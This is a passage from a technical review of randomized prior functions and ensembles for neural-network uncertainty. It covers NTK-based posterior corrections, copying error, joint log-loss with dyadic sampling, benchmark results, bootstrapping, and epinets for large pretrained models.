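| Untrained network, $K$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| NTK, $\Theta$ | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

If the training label is $y$, a member's prediction at the test input after training is $f_0(\text{test}) + 0.35\,(y - f_0(\text{training}))$, where 0.35 = 0.7/2. Over many random starts, the ensemble's predictions at the test input have mean $0.35y$ and variance 0.7725.

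Before training, the members' outputs have kernel $K$, so if training were Bayesian updating, $K$ would have to be the prior's kernel. But Bayes' rule with that prior gives a mean of $0.5y$, while the ensemble's mean is $0.35y$. Using $\Theta$ as the prior's kernel gives the right mean, but the variance is 1.755, which doesn't match the ensemble's. A prior with kernel values of 0.895, 0.35 and 1 matches both the mean and the variance for this one training input. In general, though, such a prior would have to change with the training inputs, and a prior has to be fixed before the data arrive. As He and colleagues explain, a trained wide network is a posterior sample only in special cases, such as when the two kernels are multiples of each other.

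### Supplying the missing variance

One remedy is to train only the last layer. The correction then uses $K$ as well, and the result is an exact posterior sample, but the earlier layers remain random and never adapt to the data. He and colleagues instead train all the layers and add the missing variance $\Theta - K$ to the starting function. For each ensemble member, their method is as follows:

1. Draw the starting weights $\theta_0$ as usual.
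2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set those of the final layer to zero. Call the result $\theta^*$.
3. Define the fixed function $\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top \theta^*$.
4. Train $f(x,\theta) + \delta(x)$ on the data, changing only $\theta$.

The function $\delta$ is approximately the change in the untrained network's output if its weights moved by $\theta^*$. Because $\theta^*$ is random and has no final-layer part, in the wide limit $\delta$ has kernel $\Theta - K$ and is independent of $f_0$. The sum $f_0 + \delta$ therefore has kernel $\Theta$. Since $\delta$ stays fixed during training, it does not affect the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, and the correction still uses $\Theta$. Each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$.

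Suppose the label is 1 and an ordinary member starts with outputs of 0.8 at the training input and 0.3 at the test input. After training to fit the label exactly, it outputs 0.3 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.37 at the test input. If $\delta$ is −0.5 at the training input and 0.9 at the test input, the corrected member starts with outputs of 0.3 and 1.2 instead. It also fits the label exactly after training, but it outputs 1.2 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.445 at the test input.

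Evaluating $\delta$ along with the network's ordinary output takes roughly three extra forward passes. A user can compute $\delta$ once for each training example and store the results, so it adds little to training time. But each member needs to store three sets of weights instead of one.

### The ordering of the variances

For the same two inputs, the three kinds of ensemble compare as follows.

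| Ensemble | Mean | Variance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | $0.5y$ | 0.75 | 1 − 0.5²/1 |
| Ordinary | $0.35y$ | 0.7725 | 1 − 2 × 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35² × 1 |
| Corrected with $\delta$ | $0.35y$ | 1.755 | 2 − 0.7²/2 |

He et al. proved that this ordering always holds in the wide limit, although two of the variances can be equal. Each step up in the ordering adds an amount of variance that cannot be negative, whatever the kernels are. In the example, the last-layer ensemble multiplies the training error by 0.5, the factor that leaves the least variance in $f_0$ at the test input. The ordinary ensemble multiplies it by 0.35, which leaves (0.5 − 0.35)² = 0.0225 more. Adding $\delta$ then contributes the part of its own variance that survives the correction, which is 1 − 2 × 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.35² × 1 = 0.9825.

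Whether the ordinary ensemble understates uncertainty depends on the function that generated the data. If that function is random with kernel $K$, like an untrained network, the ensemble's prediction of $0.35y$ has an expected squared error of 0.7725. This equals the ensemble's variance, so its uncertainty is correct on average. If the true function has kernel $\Theta$ instead, the expected squared error is 1.755, more than twice the ensemble's variance. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict in general when the larger variance will help, because real models are always misspecified.

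One reason to prefer $\Theta$ is consistency. The ordinary ensemble's mean is already the posterior mean under $\Theta$, so anyone who accepts that prior for predictions should accept the posterior variance too. However, $\Theta$ also depends on how the network is trained, and it is hard to see why a belief about the world should depend on learning rates. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that, with the usual scaling of weights and a single learning rate, the first layer and the biases do not train in the infinite-width limit, so they would contribute nothing to the kernel that governs training.

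An ordinary randomized prior function adds a random network with the same architecture as the trainable one, multiplied by a prior scale $\beta$. The members then start with kernel $(1+\beta^2)K$. By the same formula, after noise-free training without a penalty, the ensemble's variance is $1+\beta^2$ times that of the ordinary ensemble at every input. A $\beta$ of 1.13 would raise the variance in the example to about 1.755. This could improve calibration, but it would not change how the variance ranks the inputs, so the AUROC would stay the same if the variance were the score. In this idealised setting, a random function can improve the ranking only if its kernel has a different shape from $K$, as the kernel of $\delta$ usually does.

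### Noisy labels

These formulas assume that the network fits every label exactly, which it shouldn't do if the labels are noisy. For that case, He and colleagues combined $\delta$ with a method that adds noise to the training labels and penalizes the weights. This method is exact for linear models, and wide networks are nearly linear around their starting weights. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, the corrected ensemble has a variance of 2 − 0.7²/3 = 1.84. The same method without $\delta$, which is a plain randomized prior in its weight-penalty form, gives only 0.88 because the added noise and the penalty do not supply the variance missing from the starting function.

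Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how strong the penalty should be. For $N$ training examples, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 + \beta_N\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

and show that this corresponds to a noise variance of $N\beta_N$. (Their proof loses the factor $N$, but the stated result is correct.) A user who keeps $\beta_N$ fixed while the dataset grows tenfold is therefore assuming ten times as much noise variance.

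Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also estimate the posterior variance without an ensemble of randomly started predictions. They use ordinary training to compute most of the reduction in the prior variance $\Theta(x,x)$ due to the data. The user finds the main eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for the training inputs, trains one network with each eigenvector as its labels, and subtracts each network's starting output from its prediction. The user then weights the squared results by the eigenvalues and subtracts them from the prior variance. The estimate is too high because it omits a part of the reduction that depends on the noise. In the example with noise, it would be 1.89 instead of 1.84. The excess is at most the noise variance on the training inputs, and at most a quarter of the prior variance at a single new input. They tested the method only on a one-dimensional toy problem, where five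 such networks came close to the exact answer.

In a 2025 paper, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved what He and colleagues had assumed, that wide networks remain nearly linear when training includes the penalty. The difference between the network and its linear approximation scales roughly inversely with the square root of the width, so a network 100 times wider should have about a tenth of the difference. The difference also fell as they widened the networks in experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets.

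### Experiments with the corrected ensemble

He et al. first tested whether networks of practical size follow the theory. They generated 20 points from $y = x\sin x$ with a little noise, grouped in two clusters, and trained ensembles of 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The corrected ensemble's 95% intervals closely matched those of the exact posterior. The ordinary ensemble and a plain randomized prior gave narrower intervals, which were overconfident away from the data. With few members, however, the correction made the average prediction less accurate, because each member contained more random variation that training could not remove.

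They then used records of US flight delays from 2008, in date order. They trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on blocks of 100,000, starting at flights 700,000, 2 million, 3 million, 4 million and 5 million. On the first block, which immediately followed the training data, the corrected ensembles had slightly worse negative log-likelihoods than the ordinary one. They did better as the shift increased. The shift did not grow steadily with time, since all the ensembles did better on the block at 4 million than on the one at 3 million, possibly because of the season. Across all blocks, the corrected ensembles also had lower errors at every confidence threshold, and the advantage was largest for the most confident predictions.

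The corrected ensembles were tested on image classification by repeating the accuracy-versus-confidence test of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on MNIST digits mixed with NotMNIST letters. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, corrected ensembles of ten had over 15% lower error than every baseline. Plain randomized priors, one of the baselines, showed no comparable gain. On digits alone, the corrected ensembles made about 0.2% more errors.

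A model can improve on this test just by being less confident about everything. He and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting every ensemble's confidence on held-out digits, so the result is good evidence that $\delta$ lowered confidence specifically on the letters. But NotMNIST is a fairly easy, far-OOD dataset, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 200 units.

The advantage did not carry over to a harder task. When ten-layer convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the methods did not clearly differ in error at each confidence level or in the entropy of their predictions. The corrected ensembles and the additive form of randomized priors had the lowest errors on CIFAR-10 itself, so the extra random function helped on familiar images, but it showed no clear benefit on the unfamiliar images it was meant to flag.

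### The scale of the labels

These classification results also depend on the scale of the training labels, which has little to do with unfamiliar images. Because the theory concerns squared error, He and colleagues trained their classifiers to output a number $\kappa$ for the correct class and zero for the others, then converted the outputs to probabilities. Since $\delta$ has a fixed size, doubling $\kappa$ halves the random variation relative to the labels. Raising $\kappa$ therefore acts like lowering the prior scale, and tends to make predictions more confident.

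In the main experiments, they tuned $\kappa$ separately for each method by its accuracy on held-out familiar images, searching around a value that matched the size of the method's untrained outputs. This is fair to the baselines, but it cancels much of the extra variance. In the example, the corrected ensemble starts with twice the variance of the ordinary one, so matching would make its $\kappa$ 1.41 times as large. Its variance relative to the squared label scale would then be 1.755/2 = 0.88, against 0.77 for the ordinary ensemble, which reduces the excess from 127% to 14%. This may partly explain why there was no difference on SVHN, although the gain on NotMNIST remained under the same tuning.

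They also ran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same $\kappa$ for every method. The corrected ensembles then did slightly worse on familiar images and better on the mixture with SVHN. However, the shared value matched the corrected ensemble's larger starting outputs, so it was unusually large for an ordinary ensemble, which tends to produce overconfidence. The experiment shows that scale can determine which method looks better on unfamiliar images, but it is weak evidence that $\delta$ caused the improvement.

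### Copying error and ensemble variance

Wide-network theory also predicts that the expected squared copying error in prior fitting is twice the variance of an ordinary ensemble, or 1.545 in the example, if the predictor and the random network it copies have the same architecture. This is because the difference between the two networks starts with kernel $2K$, and training removes it the same way it removes an ordinary network's errors on the labels. The factor of two doesn't change how inputs rank. One corollary by Zanger and colleagues omits it, but their later theorem includes it.

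Zanger and colleagues also proved that, in the wide limit, half a predictor's average squared error over $k$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance of $k+1$ separately trained networks. One predictor with 14 outputs would thus be as precise as an ensemble of 15. This holds because the outputs of a network are independent in that limit, even if they share all the hidden layers. If the ordinary random target network is replaced with $\delta$, which is built from the predictor's own starting gradients, the error becomes a sample from the posterior under $\Theta$, with a variance of 1.755 in the example. Adding this error to a separate estimate of the mean gives a posterior sample for the real labels.

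They tested the equivalence on synthetic data with only ten training points. The difference between copying error and ensemble variance fell sharply as the networks became wider, including at practical widths. On photographs, however, the two methods can behave very differently. Zamyatin and colleagues' ordinary ensemble separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN well, whereas Choi and Chung's copying error did much worse than chance. The theorem did not apply exactly to this comparison, because the two experiments used different architectures and Choi and Chung's predictor was deeper than its target.

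Their results were much closer on simpler images. In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, NotMNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They tested each classifier on the other three datasets and on distorted versions of its own images. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all these combinations and ten random seeds.

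| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.940 |
| Copying error | 0.944 |
| Similarity distillation | 0.966 |
| Similarity distillation with altered training images | 0.982 |
| Similarity distillation with unlabelled OOD images | 0.986 |

The copying error and the ensemble of 15 differed by no more than the variation between seeds, as the theory predicts. However, an average over many pairs of datasets can hide large differences on individual pairs.

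Similarity distillation, the new method in the table, estimates the variance of the corrected ensemble with a single additional model. For a given test input, it trains a network whose labels are the kernel values between that input and each training input. In the example, the only label is 0.7, so the network predicts 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 at the test input. Subtracting this from the prior variance of 2 gives 1.755. To avoid training a new network for every test input, the method uses one network that takes the test input as a second input. This network has to generalise to second inputs it was not trained on.

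The strong results are not direct evidence for the correction by He and colleagues. Zanger and colleagues did not test a corrected ensemble, and to save computation they used only the derivatives of the last layer, so their kernel left out the part that $\delta$ supplies. The results in the last row also benefit from unlabelled images from the OOD datasets, which a user would rarely have in advance.

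They also used the method to explore a maze in a video game where the only reward was at the goal. Only this method found the goal in every run of all three versions. Random network distillation came closest, ahead of an ensemble with randomized priors. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents both lines of work as ways to get an ensemble's uncertainty from a single model.

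### What the wide limit leaves out

The most important omission is feature learning. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers change during training to represent features that help predict the labels. In the infinite-width limit described here, the kernel is fixed before training, so the labels cannot affect which inputs count as similar. This is why the copying error, which uses no labels, can match the variance of an ensemble trained with labels. Two classifiers of ordinary size, one trained to recognise animals and the other backgrounds, could learn very different features from the same photographs, so they should not necessarily be uncertain about the same new photographs.

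The exact results also assume squared error, very small gradient steps on the whole dataset and a fixed set of training examples. But most classifiers use cross-entropy and small random batches, and a reinforcement learning agent's data change as it learns. Zanger and colleagues note that any difference between copying error, ensembles and Bayesian posteriors in practice must come from departures from the theory's assumptions, but nobody has a general theory of the size or direction of their effects.

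Feature learning can also leave $\delta$ poorly matched to the trained network. In the example, correcting an error of 1 at the training input changes the output at the test input by 0.35. Suppose the network learns features that make the two inputs nearly equivalent, so that this change becomes 0.9. But $\delta$ still comes from the gradients at initialisation, so its values at the two inputs have a correlation of only 0.2. If the network uses the new features to cancel $\delta$ at the training input, the variance that $\delta$ contributes at the test input rises from 0.98 to 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.45. The correction would then add more uncertainty at the test input, whereas a posterior based on the new features would have less there.

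## Does the gain appear in single predictions or only in joint ones?

Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that a different coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which side. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so no test of single predictions could tell them apart. But the first gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1024, while the second gives it 1/2. The first forecaster's uncertainty is all aleatoric, so tossing the coin doesn't reduce it, whereas the second's is all epistemic and disappears after one toss.

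The two forecasters make the same marginal prediction but different joint predictions. Random prior functions are meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, so their effect might appear only in joint predictions, which calibration error and most other common measures do not evaluate.

### Scoring joint predictions

Log-loss, another name for the negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the label that occurred. Joint log-loss applies the same rule to $\tau$ labels at once:

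$$L_\tau = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)\big].$$

Suppose both forecasters predict ten tosses of the coin that always lands the same way. The one who assumes a fair coin has a joint log-loss of ln 1024 = 6.93, and the one who expects identical tosses has ln 2 = 0.69. If the coin were fair, the second forecaster would almost certainly have an infinite loss, because they gave every mixed sequence a probability of zero. A good joint score therefore requires the right amount of correlation between labels.

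For an ensemble of $M$ networks, the joint prediction is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \prod_{i=1}^\tau p_m(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_m$ contains the probabilities from member $m$. The order of the two operations matters. If two members give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5. The probability that the label occurs twice in a row at the same input is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. Two members that both say 0.5 have the same average, but their joint probability is only 0.25. Averaging hides the members' disagreement from the marginal prediction, whereas the joint prediction retains it. A single network has no disagreement to retain, so its joint log-loss is just the sum of its marginal losses.

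### Dyadic sampling

Joint log-loss is informative only if some of the test inputs are related. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Each test toss uses a coin picked at random. A forecaster who treats every toss as an independent 50/50 event can never learn which coins favour heads. But if the bag is large, this forecaster scores almost as well as an ideal one, because the same coin rarely comes up twice. With 1,000 coins and biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal forecaster's expected loss over ten tosses is about 0.0025 lower than the 50/50 forecaster's loss of 6.93.

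When inputs are random and high-dimensional, learning the label of one rarely helps much in predicting the label of another. In a logistic regression with ten-dimensional inputs, Osband and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with one that always answered 50%. Even with batches of 10,000 random inputs, the ideal forecaster's error was more than half the other's.

Dyadic sampling solves this by picking two inputs at random and drawing all ten test inputs from those two. In the coin example, this might mean five tosses each of two coins. The ideal forecaster's expected loss is then 6.19 instead of 6.93, and the gap is about 300 times larger than with random coins.

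Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a forecaster who wrongly believed that all the coins shared one bias would get a perfect score on any single coin. The mistake can show up only when a second coin is included. Pairs are enough in principle if both the truth and the model are Gaussian processes, because means and pairwise covariances determine the full joint distribution. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could still do well on pairs and badly on larger sets of inputs.

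### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, built a benchmark for comparing joint and marginal predictions. In each problem, a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns probabilities to two classes at points in the plane, and the labels are random draws from those probabilities. The problems have between 1 and 1,000 training examples and three levels of label noise. Because the true probabilities are known, the benchmark can subtract their log-loss from a model's, which leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Because the inputs are two-dimensional, ten random test points are close enough together for the joint score to work without dyadic sampling.

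The table gives average results after tuning, with the last two columns showing the excess loss for one label and for ten.

| Method | ECE | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

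Compared with the plain ensemble, the ensemble with random priors had a 25% lower joint loss, essentially the same marginal loss and a slightly higher calibration error. The plain ensemble was barely better than a single network on either loss. Langevin sampling, which approaches the exact posterior given enough computation, did best but took far longer to train. The priors helped most when there were few training examples. They may have helped by making the members more varied, since in plots of individual members, the plain ensemble's members had similar boundaries between the classes, while those with priors had quite different ones.

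This comparison favours the priors because Osband and colleagues drew the random functions from the same process that generated the data. The ensemble therefore had the correct prior, which nobody has for photographs or medical records. They also tried several kinds of bootstrapping for the ensemble with priors but not for the plain one, so bootstrapping may account for some of the gain. When they changed the activation function or width of the data-generating network, the methods' joint scores remained highly correlated with the original ones. But the labels in every version still came from a random network, and a random network should be a good prior for such labels.

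The 2022 paper extended the benchmark to inputs with up to 100 dimensions. When the researchers scored the ensembles on random test inputs, the benefit of the priors seemed to disappear in higher dimensions. With dyadic sampling, the benefit was large, and it persisted for larger training sets as the dimension grew.

Osband and colleagues then tested seven methods on ten real datasets, ranging from Iris flowers to CIFAR-10. They trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples as well as on the full datasets. After tuning, the methods did not differ significantly in marginal loss, but their joint losses differed widely and correlated at 0.94 with their scores on the synthetic problems. This pattern held on the full datasets alone. The real data make the result more convincing because their labels did not come from a random network. The comparison did not include ImageNet, which needs larger models,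 but later work on epinets (small networks attached to a large one) covers it.

### Separating the prior from the bootstrap

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the effects of random priors and bootstrapping separately by comparing a plain ensemble, an ensemble with random priors, and an ensemble with both. All three use the same random initialisation, so the differences between them come from the priors and the bootstrapping.

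Dwaracherla and colleagues first analysed linear regression, where an ensemble with both prior functions and bootstrapping can match the posterior exactly but one with prior functions alone generally cannot. They proved that increasing the variance of the prior draws cannot correct this well when the signal-to-noise ratio differs between directions in the input space.

Let $\gamma_i$ be the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$, meaning the variance that the prior expects that direction to contribute to the output, divided by the noise variance. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average of these ratios over the $d$ directions and $T$ the number of training examples. For a very large ensemble with the correct mean, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the ensemble is at least

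$$\frac{d}{2}\ln(1+T\bar\gamma) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^d \ln(1+T\gamma_i).$$

This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they differ more.

The proof relies on the ensemble's variance in each direction being proportional to the square of the exact posterior variance, which the user can correct only by adjusting one number, the variance of the prior draws. Suppose there are 100 training examples, a prior variance of 1 and two directions with ratios of 1 and 0.01.

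| | Clear direction (ratio 1) | Noisy direction (ratio 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior variance | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| Priors only, draws with variance 1 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Priors only, best single rescaling | 0.0050 | 12.9 |

The best rescaling multiplies the variance of the draws by 51.5. Even then, the variance is half the correct value in the clear direction and 26 times too much in the noisy one, where it exceeds the uncertainty before seeing any data. The bound for this example is 1.29. Bootstrapping fixes the problem because the noise it adds to the labels contributes the right amount of variance in each direction separately.

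If the ratio were 1 in both directions, multiplying the variance of the draws by 101 would give the exact posterior. With 1,000 examples, the factor would be 1,001. So even when priors alone are sufficient, the right prior scale depends on the amount of data. Bootstrapping is also unnecessary when the labels contain almost no noise, because the exact procedure would then add almost no noise.

### Results with neural networks

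Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on testbed problems with 100-dimensional inputs. In marginal predictions, none of the three ensembles was distinguishable from a single network. In joint predictions, scored by dyadic sampling, the plain ensemble was somewhat better than a single network, and the ensemble with priors was much better still. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings separately for each problem, but the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping did best when they used the same settings for all problems. This fits the linear analysis, in which an ensemble with only priors needs a different scale for each amount of data. The priors again had the same architecture as the network that generated the labels.

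They created uneven noise by switching 25% of the training labels in one class to the other. Bootstrapping then improved joint predictions, even after separate tuning, but did not significantly improve marginal ones. In problems with ten-dimensional inputs, most of the improvement came at intermediate training set sizes. The prior matters most when there are very few examples, and little epistemic uncertainty is left for the prior or bootstrapping to represent when there are very many.

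The CIFAR-10 experiments are a stronger test of the priors, because a random network may not resemble the process that labels photographs. The trainable networks had eleven convolutional blocks, and each prior was a small random network with three convolutional layers. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on 10, 100, 1,000 and all 50,000 training images. Ensembles with and without priors had similar marginal losses, slightly lower than a single network's. The priors clearly improved the joint loss, and the improvement was larger with fewer images.

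With only ten members, the priors still helped, but less. The researchers chose the best of four prior scales for each training set size, which gave these ensembles a setting to tune that the plain ones lacked. With well-tuned priors, bootstrapping by leaving out each example with a probability of 50% made both marginal and joint predictions worse, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has little label noise and ten members are too few to make up for the lost data. In another experiment with 1% random labels and a fixed prior scale, bootstrapping hurt the marginal predictions of small ensembles but helped those of larger ones, and clearly improved joint predictions. These results are compatible with the negative findings of Nixon and colleagues, which concerned small ensembles and marginal predictions.

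The least favorable result for random priors came from an experiment with corrupted labels. The researchers relabeled 25% of the training images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, assigning them to random classes among the other five. Ensembles of ten with priors performed almost the same as plain ones. Bootstrapping that kept 75% or 90% of the examples clearly improved joint predictions, and the 90% version also improved marginal predictions. This is plausibly because each member trains on a different selection of the wrong labels, so the members disagree most about the classes where the labels are least reliable. A random prior function doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't produce this kind of disagreement.

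Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that random convolutional networks are ineffective priors when labels are corrupted. But their corrupted-label experiment used all 50,000 images, while their main CIFAR-10 result averaged over several training set sizes, including 10 and 100 images, where priors help most. The larger training set may therefore explain part of the missing benefit. Repeating the corrupted-label experiment with 100 or 1,000 images would separate the two explanations.

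### When users need joint predictions

Some decisions depend on how outcomes are correlated. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types, and the service does not know which.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
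| First type enjoys it | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type enjoys it | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Going by the averages, the service would recommend films 3 and 4, and either type of user would have a 13.5% chance of disliking both. If it recommended films 1 and 2 instead, either type would almost certainly enjoy one of them. The marginal predictions lead to the worse choice even though they are perfectly accurate.

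Exploration has the same structure. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions, of which 999 give a reward half the time. The last one either always gives a reward or never does, with equal probability. A sensible agent tries that action first, because one attempt reveals which is true. An agent with only marginal predictions gives every action a 50% chance of reward, so it has no reason to prefer that one. More generally, for rewards between 0 and 1, Wen and colleagues proved that acting on an approximate joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the expected divergence from the exact posterior prediction. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, but once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5 the bound is useless because it covers the full range of the reward.

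In decision problems with up to 1,000 actions and 50-dimensional inputs, Osband and colleagues found that methods with better joint scores on the testbed also earned more reward, but marginal scores did not correlate significantly with reward. The ensembles compared by Dwaracherla and colleagues ranked the same way in a small linear problem with uneven noise. The plain ensemble did far worse than the two with priors, and the one that used both priors and bootstrapping did best.

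Choosing which examples to label also depends on joint predictions. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, used an ensemble with random priors on a toy problem where the population falls into four clusters but all the existing labels come from one. The task was to choose two more inputs to label to estimate a model's squared error over the whole population. The error in this estimate was 162 when they chose the two inputs with the highest individual uncertainty and 136 when they chose at random. Two highly uncertain inputs may lie in the same cluster, and then the second label adds little. The error fell to 45 when they planned ahead by simulating how new labels would reduce uncertainty about the estimate. Every strategy used the same kind of ensemble, so the result is evidence for using joint information but not for random priors in particular.

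Mittal and colleagues also measured joint log-loss on OOD data as they made the training sample less representative. Plain ensembles and dropout did well when the sample was representative but got much worse as the selection bias grew. Osband and colleagues had originally argued that ensembles need a prior in this situation.

Random priors hardly changed the marginal predictions, so this evidence suggests they would help little if the only goal is calibrated probabilities for a fixed classifier.

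For OOD detection, the answer depends on which score the detector uses. The entropy of the average prediction and its highest probability also depend only on marginal predictions. But mutual information and the variance between members depend on disagreement, even though a detector calculates them one input at a time. A random prior could therefore improve a disagreement score without changing marginal predictions. The testbed and CIFAR-10 experiments do not show whether it does, because they used test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs and did not measure AUROC.

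### Objections to joint scores

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, agreed that correlations between predictions matter but doubted that joint log-loss measures them well, since marginal losses largely determine it. They proposed comparing predicted correlations directly with the true ones, and checked their measures against performance in a form of active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. They are right about joint log-loss for random inputs in high dimensions, as the bag of coins illustrates. Dyadic sampling addresses this problem by choosing inputs whose labels are strongly related.

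Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning, and Active Sampling*, object that dyadic sampling tests little more than whether a model can update its predictions at two fixed points. They prefer tests based on active learning, which picks the new examples that should change the model's predictions most. They also argue that neither kind of score is better in general, since marginal log-loss suits a model that stays fixed after training, while joint log-loss suits one that keeps learning from new data.

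The chain rule of probability connects joint prediction with learning. Joint log-loss equals the sum of the losses from predicting the labels one at a time, updating on each label before predicting the next. An ensemble can update without retraining by multiplying each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the observed label. Kirsch and colleagues tried this on MNIST, using 10,000 samples from a dropout network in place of ensemble members. They added five labelled images and compared the change in accuracy with the change from full retraining.

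| New images | Updating by joint prediction | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |

Updating did not help with random images and did harm with informative ones. Dropout also had poor joint predictions on the testbed, so a method with random priors might do better. Kirsch and colleagues expect ordinary ensembles to struggle too, because a few labels can rule out most members of a small ensemble. An agent that retrains its members on new data avoids this problem, but its success then depends on more than its initial joint predictions.

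Real datasets pose another difficulty because each test image has only one recorded label, which dyadic sampling repeats whenever it repeats the image. Suppose a model has no information about two CIFAR-10 images except that each has one fixed label out of ten. It should give the correct pair of labels a probability of 1/100, for a joint log-loss of 4.6 however often the images are repeated. A single network that gives every class 10% has a joint log-loss of 23.0 over ten predictions, although it is no worse at identifying the images. An ensemble whose members make confident but different predictions can therefore score much better than a single network without being any better at identifying the images.

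This properly rewards representing epistemic uncertainty, but it makes the size of the gains hard to interpret. The joint loss also favours large ensembles, because one good member is enough to keep it low. If one member out of 100 gives both correct labels a probability of 1 and the rest give them 0, the joint log-loss over ten repetitions is 4.6, whereas the ten marginal losses add up to 46. This may partly explain why the priors helped more in ensembles of 100 than in ensembles of ten.

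Much of the evidence also comes from one group. Osband, Wen, Van Roy and their colleagues at DeepMind developed the benchmark and dyadic sampling and ran most of the experiments that favour random priors, and Osband had earlier introduced randomized prior functions. Their code is public, and the linear results can be checked by hand. But an independent comparison of ensembles with and without priors, scored on both joint loss and OOD detection, would be more informative than another run of the same benchmark.

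## Does the gain carry over to large pretrained networks?

The largest gains in joint prediction came from ensembles of 100 small networks. The compute needed for an ensemble grows in proportion to its number of members, so hardly anyone would train 100 copies of a large image classifier, let alone of a language model. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer for this reason. They proposed the epinet, a small network with a trainable part and a fixed random part, which attaches to a single large network and replaces the ensemble.

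### How an epinet works

An ensemble makes a different prediction for each member. An epinet makes a different one for each value of the epistemic index $z$, a vector of random numbers that the user draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the large base network has output $\mu(x)$ and hidden features $\phi(x)$, the combined output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x),z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x),z),$$

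where $\sigma^L$ is the trainable part of the epinet and $\sigma^P$ is the fixed prior. In its simplest form, the prior contains one random network $p_i$ for each component of the index and outputs $\sum_i z_i\,p_i(x)$. Every draw of $z$ therefore gives a new random function. The trainable part also ends by multiplying its output by $z$, so it can learn to cancel the prior for all draws at once.

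An epinet can change joint predictions a good deal while leaving marginal ones almost unchanged, because the prior's outputs average to zero over all draws of $z$. Suppose there are two classes and $z$ is a single number. At a training input, the prior outputs $1.5z$ and the trainable part learns to output $-1.5z$, so $z$ no longer affects the prediction. At an unfamiliar input, the base network outputs 0.3, the prior outputs $z$ and the trainable part outputs $-0.2z$, for a total of $0.3 + 0.8z$. The first class then has a probability of 0.750 if $z = 1$ and 0.378 if $z = -1$. The average over these two draws is 0.564, close to the 0.574 from the base network alone. But the probability of seeing the first class twice at this input is 0.35, compared with 0.32 for two independent predictions.

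For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet in the usual way, for 90 passes over the data, and freeze its weights.
2. Feed its last hidden layer to the epinet as features.
3. At each training step, draw five values of $z$ and adjust the trainable part to reduce the ordinary cross-entropy loss over these draws. Continue for nine passes over the data.
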